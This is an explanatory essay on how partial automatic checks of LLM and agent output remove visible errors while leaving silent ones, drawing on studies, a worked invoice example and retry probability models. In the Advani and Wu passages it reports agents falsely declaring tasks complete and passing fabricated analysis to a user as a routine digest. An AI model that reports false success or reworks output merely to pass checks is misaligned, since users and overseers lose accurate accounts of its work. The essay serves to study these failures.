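# Partial verifiers that remove visible AI errors and leave substantive ones

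## Automatic checks and the errors they can and cannot see

An automatic check is a program that tests whether a piece of output meets a fixed condition. Programmers have run such checks on their own code for decades. They now also run them on output from large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that write text and code, and from agents, which are LLMs that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as databases, web pages and other programs. An LLM can answer the same request differently each time, and it often produces more than anyone has time to read. A check takes few resources to run, so developers can apply it to all of the output.

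Most checks in everyday use are partial verifiers, which test some but not all of the conditions an output must meet to be correct. An invoice record can have every field in place and still show the wrong amount. If a check mainly removes mistakes that people would have noticed anyway, the remaining errors are mainly ones that nobody notices, and a system may seem more reliable when some of its failures have only become hidden. Whether that happens depends on what each check tests and what it takes for someone to notice an error.

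### Four checks and one folder of invoices

Suppose a small company gives an AI agent a folder of forty supplier invoices. The agent must copy each invoice into a structured record, write a short program that adds up the records, and write a memo stating the total and the tax the company can reclaim, with links to the tax rules that allow it. The example and the mistakes below are invented, but the four checks the company runs are ordinary ones.

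The records go through a schema check, which rejects any record that doesn't match the schema. A schema specifies which fields a record has, which of them are compulsory, and what type of value each one holds. Developers often write both the data and the schema in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs field names with values. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* documents a feature that makes a model's answers conform to a schema. A developer can require that a value come from a fixed list, that a number lie within a range, or that a piece of text match a pattern such as a date or an email address. One example in the documentation is a weather record whose unit must be F or C and whose temperature must lie between −130 and 130. A record that gives 25 degrees on a day when it was 5 fits that schema. OpenAI warns that the output "can still contain mistakes", and that a model may make up values when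 its input has nothing to do with the schema. In the invoice example, the schema check rejects one record because it has no date and another because it gives the amount in words.

The agent's program goes through a linter and a type checker, which examine its text without running it and have no information about what the program is for. The linter applies a list of rules, some about style and others that pick out likely mistakes. It reports `totl`, a name the program uses but never defines. The type checker works out what kind of value each expression holds and looks for operations that do not fit. It reports that the program tries to add a delivery charge, stored as text, to a number.

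A citation validator looks up the references in the agent's memo. For a link, it requests the page and reads the server's status code, where 200 means success and 404 means the page was not found. For a scholarly or legal reference, it searches a registry for a matching title or number. These lookups test whether the source exists. Some validators also compare the source with the sentence that cites it, which is a much harder test. The validator flags one link in the memo that leads nowhere.

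The fourth check, a unit test, runs a small part of the program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected output. A test here might use three invoices of 100, 200 and 300 and require a total of 600. The agent's program skips the last invoice in any list, so it returns 300 and the test fails. This is the only one of the four checks that runs the code and compares the result with a right answer, but it covers only the chosen inputs, and the expected answer depends on how well the test's writer understood the task. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of failures in a personal-assistant agent that Wu operates, describes a function that looked for a file in three locations. In the live system the file was in none of them, and for five days the function fell back to a mode that filtered nothing, without raising an alert. Its unit tests passed throughout because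 whoever wrote them had arranged the test files using the same wrong assumption about the file's location.

The agent has made ten mistakes in all:

| The agent's mistake | Which check catches it |
|---|---|
| A record has no invoice date | Schema check |
| A record gives the amount in words | Schema check |
| The program uses an undefined name, `totl` | Linter |
| The program adds text to a number | Type checker |
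| The memo links to a page that does not exist | Citation validator |
| The program skips the last invoice | Unit test |
| A record gives 1,820 where the invoice says 1,280 | None |
| The program adds a supplier's refund as if it were a bill | None |
| The memo cites a real tax rule that does not cover these purchases | None |
| A variable named `net_total` holds the total including tax | None |

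The last four errors get through because 1,820 is a valid number, the unit test contained no refunds, the tax rule exists, and `net_total` is a legal name. The company could catch more errors with more checks of the same kinds. A unit test with a refund would expose the faulty addition, and a rule that each invoice's lines must sum to its total would expose many misread amounts. To find the tax error, however, someone has to know what the company bought and what the rule covers. Finding such an error takes a deep audit, a costly examination of whether an output is correct, by an expert, against a reference answer, or with far stronger tests.

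### Two distinctions, not one

The table mixes two properties of an error that people easily confuse. The first is whether the person or system receiving the output gets a signal that something is wrong. A visible error produces such a signal, for example a crash or a parse failure, in which the receiving program cannot make sense of the format. A silent error produces none, so the recipient takes the output for correct until someone examines its content or its consequences appear. The second property is what is wrong with the output. Surface errors are errors of form, such as a missing field, a broken link or a syntax mistake, while substantive errors are errors of content, such as a wrong value, an unsupported claim or a program that does the wrong thing.

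Surface errors are often visible and substantive errors are often silent, which is why the two distinctions tend to collapse into one. All four combinations occur, though:

| | Visible | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Surface** | The program uses the undefined name `totl` and crashes | `net_total` holds the total including tax, and the printed figure is still right |
| **Substantive** | The agent mistakes order numbers for invoice numbers, and the ledger rejects a duplicate | The records are valid JSON and the total is wrong |

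In the ledger case, suppose the agent has misunderstood the documents and copied the purchase order number into the invoice number field. Two invoices belong to the same order, and the company's ledger requires unique invoice numbers, so the program stops with an error message. A rule that nobody wrote with this mistake in mind has exposed a deep misunderstanding within seconds. If every order had produced exactly one invoice, the rule would not have caught it.

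The company still gets the right figure despite the misnamed variable, and no tool in the example checks whether a variable's name matches what it holds. The wrong name may stay harmless for years, but it may also lead the next programmer or agent to add tax to a figure that already includes it, which would be a substantive error.

The wrong total in valid JSON is the clearest example of a substantive, silent error. Data services also produce such errors. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) covers 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data. Eleven responded to at least one plausible request mistake with a success status code (200) and well-formed but wrong data. Some, for instance, ignored a misnamed filter and returned results for a broader query than the agent intended.

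Errors of form and content overlap more than the table suggests. A dead link is a surface error, but if the agent made up the tax rule, the link is also a sign of an unsupported claim, and a check on form has found an error of content. The claim may still go uncorrected if someone only replaces the link without questioning it.

Computer engineers drew much the same distinctions well before LLMs. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) classifies failures from several separate viewpoints, including domain and detectability. Domain is whether the content or the timing of what a system delivers is wrong. Detectability is whether the system warns its users of the failure, which is "signaled" if it does and "unsignaled" if it does not. The paper also defines failure by what the system is supposed to do, not by its written specification, so a system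 can meet its specification and still fail, as with the wrong total in valid JSON. A silent error in the sense used here corresponds to the paper's unsignaled failure. The paper uses "silent failure" to mean that a system delivers nothing at all, which its users would usually notice.

*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI agent's success depends on whether a tool's error is visible. The researchers stopped recorded runs of online-shopping workflows at a chosen step and had an agent continue from three versions of it, in which the tool had returned the correct value, a plausible wrong value in the right format, or an open failure such as an error message. In one example of a wrong value, a profile tool labels a user who mostly watches local football videos "blockchain" instead of "local sports" because one of the videos mentioned the word. Across 167 such steps and ten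 recent LLMs, a silent wrong value roughly halved the rate of successful answers compared with the correct value. The agents consistently did better after an open failure, even though it gave them no value at all. Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment measures how much silent errors affect success but not how often they occur.

### Visible to whom?

Whether an error is visible depends on who receives the signal, so when several parties handle an output, a claim that an error is visible needs to specify to whom. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) includes an example from its own experiments. The program that ran the agent sent a setting that the LLM did not accept, and the server returned code 400, the standard response to a faulty request. The program caught the error and discarded it. Every task ended after a single call to the model, but the log looked plausible,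 so the people who read it saw no sign of the error.

Cloud engineers call one form of this problem gray failure. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) described it in *Gray Failure*, drawing on incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Large computer systems use failure detectors to find broken parts so that the system can replace or restart them. A common method is the heartbeat, a regular message showing that a component is still running. If the part of a server that handles requests gets stuck but the part that sends heartbeats keeps working, the detector reports the server as healthy even though customers get no service. Huang and colleagues define gray failure as occurring when at least one application observes that the system is unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy. They call this mismatch "differential observability".

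In one of their cases, a detector missed a failure that was obvious to the customer. Some virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) had lost much of their network connection, for instance because of a faulty driver. The detector received their heartbeats through the physical host machine, by a route that bypassed the broken network. It therefore detected no fault, and repair began only after a customer complained.

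Much like that detector, a partial verifier tests one path while the failure lies on another. If the company's four checks all pass and the bookkeeper then finds that the total does not match the bank statement, the company has a gray failure in nearly the original sense. The analogy is limited because Huang and colleagues sort cases by what the observer and the application each report, and when both report good health, they count no failure or at most a minor fault that has yet to cause trouble. With AI output, the worst cases fall into this category, where the checks pass and the bookkeeper is satisfied but the total is wrong. A cloud customer can notice a slow connection while using it, but a bookkeeper who sees a total of 1,820 has no comparable sign that it should have been 1,280.

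Wu applies the idea of gray failure to the personal-assistant agent mentioned above and reaches a similar conclusion. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks, but over about eight weeks Wu documented 22 incidents in which it failed while every automated indicator showed it was working normally. In one, a program saved error messages from rejected requests among the notes that an LLM was due to summarise. The LLM turned them into an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the system sent the fabricated analysis to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls this pattern "fail-plausible". Any program could have recognised the original error code, but the automatic checks did not detect the error once the LLM had rewritten it as news.

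Wu estimates that people caught roughly 70% of the silent failures by reading what the system sent them, and that unit tests caught almost none. The unit test figure follows from how Wu chose the cases, since a failure that a test caught would never have become a silent incident. The 70% is more informative, but it comes from one system with one human operator, who classified the incidents with an AI assistant. It also covers only failures that someone eventually noticed.

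### Counting silent failures: the MAESTRO study

In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted silent failures in multi-agent systems, in which several LLM agents divide a task among themselves. They assembled 12 such systems, many of them official examples from popular programming frameworks, for tasks such as travel planning, stock research and marketing. They ran each system at least 20 times, with a limit of ten minutes per run. Across the experiments, they used six models to power the systems: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Where an answer's correctness had to be judged, they used GPT-4o-mini. The failure counts appear in a part of the paper covering only three of the 12 systems, all working on the same tasks, but the heading of the counts refers to all experiments.

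| Kind of failure | Share of all failures | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or underspecified output | 47.61% | Silent |
| Wrong fact or entity | 27.66% | Silent |
| Empty answer | 15.96% | Explicit |
| Exception (the program stops with an error) | 6.38% | Explicit |
| Timeout | 1.86% | Explicit |
| Other | 0.54% | Explicit |

Ma and colleagues give totals of 75.17% silent and 24.84% explicit. The classes in the right-hand column are inferred. They are the ones that reproduce those totals to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

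Nearly half of the failures thus fall under "missing or underspecified output", and probably not all of them were silent. The category covers responses that lack detail the task required. If a user asks which country a politician comes from and gets a paragraph that names no country, the user will probably notice. Counting the whole category as visible would lower the silent share to about 28%, so the true figure for a human reader lies between 28% and 75%, depending on how many of those responses readers would have accepted as complete.

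The sorting was also unstable. Ma and colleagues gave the same responses to three other LLM judges, which often disagreed about the type of failure. When one system apologized and said it could not answer the question, one judge called the reply an empty answer, which counts as an explicit failure. Another called it a wrong fact, which counts as a silent failure, even though any reader could see that the system had not answered.

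The silent share is the proportion of failures that are silent, so a system with a high share may still rarely fail silently. Ma and colleagues also varied the models, the design of the systems and their access to web search, but did not compare systems with and without checks, so their result gives no evidence on whether checks produced this mix of failures.

All six models are small or inexpensive and date from 2025 or earlier, and they failed in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing when it was uncertain, which is a visible failure, while GPT-4o-mini tended to give complete answers with wrong facts. A different choice of models would have produced a different total.

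There is some reason to expect that stronger models would have made a larger share of silent errors. *WorldBench* (2026) tested nine models on office tasks in a simulated workspace. EuroLLM-9B, the weakest, produced 5.1 malformed actions per task and ran out of steps in 58% of tasks, compared with 0.4 and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest. The most common failure was wrong output among the stronger models and running out of steps among the smallest. Wrong output is not always silent, since a user may spot some of it at a glance, but the failures that become less common as models improve are visible ones.

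*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied a narrower category, false success, in which an agent reports that it has completed a task when the database shows otherwise. Its share of failures varied widely by task and model. The main data were 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Advani classified the closing message of each failed conversation by its wording, and a manual review of 200 cases agreed with 91.5% of the labels. False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and close to half in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom. Across models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

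A second set of tasks, with older models, gave 75.8%. The close match with the MAESTRO figure looks coincidental, because Advani counted only failed runs in which the agent had explicitly declared success or failure, and left out two agent designs that declare success whatever happens. The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer could check the result independently, whereas in the airline and retail tasks only the agent had access to the records. Advani offers this as a hypothesis, since it rests on a single set of tasks with 15 cases of false success.

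## The argument that checking makes the remaining errors silent

Counts of silent failures like these leave open whether checking changes the mix of errors. The argument that it does has five steps:

1. Cheap automatic checks test the form of an output, or its behaviour in a few cases.
2. People would have noticed most of the errors that these checks catch anyway.
3. The errors that remain after checking are therefore mostly silent.
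4. Users, and managers who track error counts, take a fall in visible errors for a fall in all errors.
5. Part of the apparent gain in reliability is therefore not real.

*Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), comes close to the first three steps. If an LLM's code calls a function that does not exist, the program fails as soon as someone runs it, so Willison considers such errors the least harmful kind. He worries more about mistakes that the compiler or interpreter (the software that translates or executes code) does not catch. But he does not claim that automatic checks make anything worse. He describes running the code as a free form of fact-checking, and advises programmers to test the code by hand too.

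### Premise 1: what a test can establish

The best-known version of premise 1 comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Structured programming* (August 1969) that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His reason was that a program has to work for far more inputs than anyone can try.

Dijkstra repeated the remark in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), using the example of a computer his university had bought, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that nobody could establish that the circuit was correct without considering its internal structure. For programs, he wanted a proof based on the program's text. The computer scientist Bertrand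 Meyer, in *Seven Principles of Software Testing* (2008), reads the remark as defining testing as trying to make a program fail. On this reading, a failed test is firm evidence of a fault, but a passed test is only weak evidence of quality.

Dijkstra's "never" is too strong, however. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a function with a finite set of inputs is provably correct if it passes a test on every input. That method could now be used on his multiplier. A processor core that performs a billion multiplications a second would take about seven months to test all the pairs, and a thousand cores would take about five hours. But the same thousand cores would take some 10<sup>19</sup> years to test every pair of 64-bit numbers. Some checks that take little compute also test content, such as the rule about the sum of an invoice's lines.

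Researchers can measure how much a particular check leaves untested by running it on outputs that a deep audit has found to be wrong. The share that passes is the check's false acceptance rate. A less direct method is to look at how many constraints the check can test against. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,501 public API descriptions with 721,320 parameters, the individual settings in a request. Only 15.2% of the parameters had a machine-checkable constraint, such as a list of permitted values. For the rest, a schema check can test little more than the basic type.

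Unit tests have a different kind of gap. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers 1,030 recorded runs of seven agent frameworks on security-focused tasks and reports 170 confirmed silent failures, in which the tests passed despite a security problem. This shows that the tests were partial, but not what the mix of errors would have been without them.

### Premise 2: would people have noticed anyway?

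The invented functions Willison describes fit premise 2 well, because a program that called one would have crashed even if nobody had run a linter. Computer memory is a clear counterexample to the premise.

Memory stores data as ones and zeros, called bits, and a stray particle or a defect can flip one of them. Without a check, the machine continues with the wrong value. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a paper on computing with encrypted data, defines it as a hardware failure that produces incorrect results without any log entry, exception or error report. A parity check adds one bit to each group of, say, eight bits, and sets it so that the total number of ones is even. If the machine later finds an odd number of ones in the group, a bit has flipped, and the machine can raise an error instead of using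 the value. *Hardware Error Recovery*, a chapter of the textbook *Architecture Design for Soft Errors*, describes this as converting silent data corruption into detected unrecoverable errors. They are unrecoverable because parity doesn't show which bit is wrong.

Like the checks in the invoice example, a parity check takes little computation and catches only some errors. It doesn't test what a number means, and it misses two flipped bits in the same group because the count of ones is even again. But most of the errors it catches would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so it lowers the share of errors that are silent and raises the number that are visible. According to the textbook chapter, detection can also cause extra alarms, for example when a bit flips in a value the program was never going to use again. Someone who judged the machine by its error reports would think it had become less reliable.

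Parity checks also leave silent errors. If the processor miscalculates, the memory stores the wrong result with a parity bit that matches it. According to the paper on encrypted computing, reports from Meta, Google and Alibaba confirm that processors and AI chips still corrupt data silently in production, despite extensive validation.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect in services that AI agents use. They sent deliberately altered requests to commercial data services from 27 vendors. One service searches for people by seniority and company size. Its term for a vice president is `vp`, and a request for `vice_president` returned a success code but no results. When the request gave the size range as `51-200` instead of `51,200`, the service ignored the range and returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no size limit.

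Excluding requests that the servers interpreted correctly, all 111 that broke a machine-checkable rule produced an error. A schema validator raised 110 of those errors before the request reached the vendor. When the rule appeared only in the written description, 44 of 61 requests failed silently. The two groups involved different parameters, which may differ in other ways, but the researchers also tested a single parameter under both conditions. When its description gave only one example of an accepted department name, agents running on twelve models chose an unaccepted name in all 88 scored attempts. With the full list in the schema, none of 89 attempts failed. Most of that improvement came from showing the models the list, since they rarely chose a value outside it that the validator would have to reject. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, the company whose gateway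 ran the validator.

Fabricated references are another counterexample, since a reader who does not look them up sees nothing wrong.

A check can therefore raise or lower the share of remaining errors that are silent. The share rises if the check removes a larger fraction of the visible errors than of the silent ones, and falls if it removes a smaller fraction. A schema check can do either, depending on which errors it catches. It can reject an invoice record with no date, which the company's ledger might well have rejected anyway, or a misspelled search filter, which the vendor would have silently ignored.

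A badly written schema could even turn a visible error into a silent one. Li and colleagues describe a car-listing service whose documentation gave vehicle condition as "used or new", although the service also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When a task called for certified pre-owned cars, the agents requested `used` in all 23 attempts and received plausible listings of the wrong kind. The schema did not enforce the incomplete list. If it had, it would have rejected `cpo` and accepted `used`, and an agent trying to get its request accepted would have had a further reason to send `used`.

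Whether checking makes errors silent also depends on what happens after a check fails. In the experiments in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, unguarded agents gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time. Attaching a warning to the suspect data lowered this only to 70.1%, even though the agents became less confident and many of them mentioned the warning. A short instruction allowing the answer "cannot be determined" reduced it to 18.2%. When the surrounding software withheld the suspect value, only 1.7% of answers were wrong. Withholding works because the agent then declines to answer, so the user sees that the answer is missing instead of receiving a wrong number.

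To settle premise 2 for a given check, researchers would have to give unchecked outputs to their usual recipients. They would then record which errors the recipients notice, and how soon, among those the check would have caught. The answer will differ between recipients. A program that imports invoices stops at a missing date, while a person skimming a list of invoices may not notice it.

### Premise 3: Beizer's residue

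Dijkstra's remark leaves open what kind of bugs remain after testing. In *Software Testing Techniques*, Boris Beizer (1990) described them in his first law, the pesticide paradox, which holds that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual".

Under the law, testing selects among existing bugs, removing the ones it can find and leaving the rest. The name wrongly suggests that new bugs adapt to the tests, as insects evolve resistance. In a comment on Google Testing Blog's *The plague of repetitiveness* (2009), a reader wrote that bugs do not grow immune and that the technique has simply cleared the area where programmers applied it.

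Beizer's corollary that test suites wear out describes programmers adapting over time. They learn from the bugs that tests report and make fewer of that kind, so an old set of tests finds fewer and fewer bugs. He does not say that they start making more of the other kinds. An AI agent that reads a failed test's error message and rewrites its program until the test passes is closer to the insects, because the test influences what the agent produces next.

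Beizer argues in his second law, the complexity barrier, that software grows in complexity to the limit of what people can manage, and that its bugs become more complex with it. Better testing doesn't necessarily lead to better software, because it lets programmers attempt harder systems. Dijkstra had seen something similar with faster hardware. When processing power grew a thousandfold in ten to fifteen years, people took on programs that were beyond their ability to write.

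A company whose agent does well on invoices may give it the tax return next. If silent errors then increase, the harder work may be the cause, and the checks may be working as they did before. A fair comparison of a system with and without a check therefore has to use the same tasks.

Even if Beizer is right, premise 3 does not follow, because people may notice bugs that tests miss. For example, a linter doesn't prevent an agent from running out of time or answering the wrong question, but users notice both. Whether the remaining errors are "mostly" silent also depends on how many of each kind there are. If an agent makes 90 visible and 10 silent errors and a check removes 80 of the visible ones, the silent share rises from 10% to 50%, which is still not a majority.

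Wu's record of the personal-assistant agent fits the idea that checking leaves silent errors behind. The automatic checks missed the incidents the first time but later blocked 87% of them from recurring, so a check can block a silent error once someone knows what to look for.

To test premise 3, researchers would need to thoroughly audit a random sample of accepted outputs and find out which of the errors the ordinary recipients had noticed by themselves. They would need to do the same for a sample of unchecked outputs.

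### Premises 4 and 5: reading the error count

In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), Dan Klein, a professor at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the AI company Scaled Cognition, says that a drop in hallucinations comforts him no more than hearing that an iceberg is mostly under water. The article suggests that people may stop checking facts altogether if AI is right often enough. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* similarly argues that people gradually learn to treat the output of reliable automation as authoritative, and that the remaining errors get through because nobody is looking for them.

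A fall in visible errors is often good evidence of a fall in all errors, because a better model may make fewer visible and hidden errors alike. Meyer, though sceptical of what tests reveal about quality, accepts that a systematic record of the faults found can give clues about how many remain. A check weakens this evidence because it removes visible errors without making the model more accurate. An engineer who installed the check can allow for this when reading the error count, but a customer may not know that the check exists.

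Researchers could test premise 4 directly by giving people batches of output with the same number of silent errors but different numbers of visible ones, asking them to estimate the total, and recording how carefully they verify each batch. If people who see fewer visible errors make lower estimates and verify less carefully, the premise holds for them.

One objection to premise 5 is that visible errors are errors too. A crash wastes time and can stop a business from working, so a check that prevents crashes is a real improvement. The improvement looks larger than it is when somebody assumes that silent errors have fallen by as much as visible ones, or when the system has replaced a visible failure with a silent one, for instance by guessing a value where it used to stop with an error message. A company could measure the real gain by counting failures on the same tasks before and after adding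 the check, both in its error log and in a deep audit. If failures fall by more in the log than in the audit, the difference is the part of the apparent gain that is not real.

### Share, number and harm

The claim that checking makes errors silent can mean that a larger share of the remaining errors is silent, that there are more silent errors than before, or that errors do more harm. In the following invented example, only the first happens. An agent copies 100 invoices and makes 20 errors, each in a different record. A check rejects 15 of the faulty records, 14 with a visible error and one with a silent error, and a clerk enters them correctly by hand.

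| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Visible errors, costing $10 each | 16 | 2 |
| Silent errors, costing $200 each | 4 | 3 |
| All errors | 20 | 5 |
| Silent share | 20% | 60% |
| Total cost of errors | $960 | $620 |

The share of errors that are silent triples, but the number of silent errors and the total cost both fall. If the clerk's work costs $10 a record, the company still pays only $770. Premise 5 also holds in a mild form, because an error log that records only visible errors would show an 88% fall when the real fall is 75%.

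When a check mainly removes visible errors, the share of remaining errors that are silent rises almost by definition. To avoid circularity, the argument has to classify errors by whether people would have noticed them without the check. Otherwise every error the check catches counts as visible, including a flipped bit that only a parity check revealed.

Whether the number of silent errors rises depends on how the company uses the check. It cannot rise as long as a careful clerk handles the rejected records. But if the agent instead redoes each of the 15 records until it passes, and two of the replacements contain a wrong amount, there are five silent errors, one more than without the check. The number would also rise if the company, pleased with the result, gave the agent 200 invoices instead of 100 and the error rates stayed the same.

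Harm depends on the stakes and on human review. One wrong tax claim may cost more than a year of crashes, so a small change in the number of silent errors can outweigh a large change in visible ones. Review can matter even more. Suppose the frequent visible errors had made the bookkeeper suspicious enough to compare every record with its invoice, and this caught three of the four silent errors before they did any damage. Errors would then have cost $360 without the check. With the check, errors cost $620 if the bookkeeper stops comparing, even though the agent's output contains fewer silent errors than before. They cost $220 if the bookkeeper keeps comparing and again misses only one.

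## What discarding, retrying and repairing do to the mix of errors

In the example of the 100 invoices, the same check left three silent errors when a clerk redid the rejected records and five when the agent did. A small probability model can describe more generally what happens when a system discards, retries or repairs rejected outputs.

### Correct, visibly wrong or silently wrong

Suppose each attempt at a task is correct with probability *c*, visibly wrong with probability *v* and silently wrong with probability *s*, where *c* + *v* + *s* = 1. As before, visible errors are those the recipient would have noticed without the check. The idealised check rejects every visible error and passes everything else. If *c* = 0.70, *v* = 0.20 and *s* = 0.10, then without a check 100 requests give 70 correct outputs, 20 visible errors and 10 silent ones.

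If the system discards whatever the check rejects, 20 requests go unanswered and 10 of the remaining 80 outputs are silently wrong. The rate of silent errors per request is still *s*, but their share of the accepted output rises from 10% to *s*/(*c* + *s*), or 12.5%.

If the system retries, the 20 failed requests get a second attempt, which on average gives 14 correct outputs, 2 silent errors and 4 more rejections. A third attempt at those 4 gives 2.8 correct outputs, 0.4 silent errors and 0.8 rejections, and so on. The silent errors per request add up to

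*s* + *vs* + *v*<sup>2</sup>*s* + … = *s*/(1 − *v*) = *s*/(*c* + *s*),

or 12.5 per 100 requests. The result also follows without the sum. A request ends as soon as an attempt is either correct or silently wrong, and the odds between those two are *c* to *s*, here 7 to 1.

| Per 100 requests | Correct | Visibly wrong | No answer | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 70 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
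| Discard rejected outputs | 70 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Retry until one passes | 87.5 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |

Retrying lowers the total number of errors from *v* + *s* to *s*/(*c* + *s*), or from 30 to 12.5. The total falls as long as the model sometimes gets the task right, because some rejected requests then end in a correct output. But for every seven visible errors that retrying turns into correct outputs, it turns one into a silent error.

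### Retries fall mostly on hard tasks

The calculation so far treats all tasks as equally hard. Suppose instead that half of them are easy, with *c* = 0.95, *v* = 0.04 and *s* = 0.01, and half are hard, with *c* = 0.45, *v* = 0.36 and *s* = 0.19. The averages are the same as before, so the first attempt still gives 70 correct outputs, 20 visible errors and 10 silent ones. The retries turn out worse, however:

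| Per 100 requests | 50 easy tasks | 50 hard tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at the first attempt | 47.5 | 22.5 | 70 |
| Rejected at the first attempt | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Silently wrong at the first attempt | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Silently wrong after retrying | 0.5 | 14.8 | 15.4 |

Eighteen of the 20 rejected outputs come from hard tasks, where 30% of the outputs that pass are silently wrong, compared with 1% on easy tasks. Silent errors therefore rise to about 15.4 per 100 requests, though total errors still fall by almost half.

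Rao, Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026). They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer each problem up to eight times and automatically checked its final answers against a reference. Three mathematicians with PhDs graded random samples of passing answers, 100 from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group an answer came from. They judged 28% of the answers unsound for problems where exactly one of the first two attempts had passed, 35% where the first pass came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% where it came on the fifth to eighth.

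An answer counted as unsound if its reasoning was faulty, even if its final result was right. Many of the unsound answers probably did have the right result, since the check had already compared the final results. These are silent errors for a student who wants to learn the proof, but not for someone who needs only the number.

A more extreme simulation in *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) used stored answers from small, older models to mathematics and programming problems that they rarely solved. The models had an average of 16 attempts per problem, and attempts left over once a problem had an accepted answer went to problems that still had none. With a check that accepted 5% of wrong answers, 62% to 79% of the problems ended with an accepted wrong answer, depending on the model and the problems. When the check accepted only 1% of wrong answers, about 15% to 17% did.

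The simulation assumes that the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers. Because this rate applies to every attempt, if a model cannot solve a problem, the chance that at least one of 16 wrong answers is accepted is 56%. A stronger model would face fewer problems it cannot solve, so the result matters most for systems that keep retrying at the edge of what their model can do.

### How costly a silent error has to be

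Whether retrying is worthwhile depends on how much worse a silent error is than a visible one. Suppose a visible error or an unanswered request does 1 unit of harm, and a silent error does *H* units. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the total harm over 100 requests is 20 + 10*H* without retries and 15.4*H* with them. Retrying therefore does more harm than good when *H* is above about 3.7, even though it halves the number of errors. In the invoice example, a silent error cost 20 times as much as a visible one. At that ratio, retrying would raise the total harm from 220 to 307.

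If all tasks were equally hard, the break-even point would be (*c* + *s*)/*s*, which is 8 with the averages used here. It is 96 for the easy tasks alone and 3.4 for the hard ones. A system that could tell easy tasks from hard ones should therefore retry the easy ones much more readily. Systems usually cannot do this in advance, but a rejection strongly suggests that the task is hard, because 90% of the rejected outputs in the example come from hard tasks.

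Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, measured this trade-off on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They generated 200 programs per exercise with each model and used the exercises' original unit tests as the check. They then tested whether the accepted program was correct with HumanEval+, a much larger collection of tests. An accepted program earned 1 point if it was correct and lost points if it was wrong, and an exercise with no accepted program scored 0.

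When the penalty for a wrong program was 4 points, the best policy for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, which were current in 2024, was to stop after at most five attempts, even though attempts themselves were not penalized. With a high enough penalty, the best policy was not to try at all. The best number of attempts varied by model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with further attempts. For the Code Llama models it rose slowly, so more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low.

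Stroebl and colleagues attribute the early stopping point to the mix of easy and hard exercises. They estimate that 58% of the exercises were easy for Llama 3.1 8B, which solved them 87% of the time and the rest 13% of the time. In their model, the tests pass a quarter of the wrong programs. With these figures, a program accepted at the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. After one rejection, the exercise is probably a hard one, so a program accepted at the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time, and one accepted at the third only 42%. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third attempt is the first that does more harm than good on average.

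Limiting the number of attempts is a crude way to give up on hard tasks. Bae tested a finer method that directs attempts towards problems a related model has solved before. With a perfect check, the method raised the share of problems solved in the hardest set from 14% to 27%. With a false acceptance rate of 5%, the gain almost disappeared, because the check had already accepted wrong answers to most of the hopeless problems, so they received no further attempts anyway.

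### The precision ceiling

In the example with equally hard tasks, even unlimited retries bring the share of correct answers only to 87.5%. This is the precision of the accepted output, the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Stroebl and colleagues derive the same limit for any check that sometimes passes wrong outputs. More samples raise the chance that something passes without raising the chance that an accepted output is correct.

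A weak model therefore cannot always catch up with a strong one by retrying. If the strong model's first attempts are correct more often than the weak model's accepted outputs, the weak model stays behind however many attempts it gets. On HumanEval+, several of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with infinitely many attempts.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a finite number of attempts. Let *a* be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes the check, and *w* the probability that it is wrong and passes. If the system makes *N* independent attempts and picks one of the accepted outputs at random, it delivers a correct output with probability

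*a*/(*a* + *w*) × [1 − (1 − *a* − *w*)<sup>*N*</sup>].

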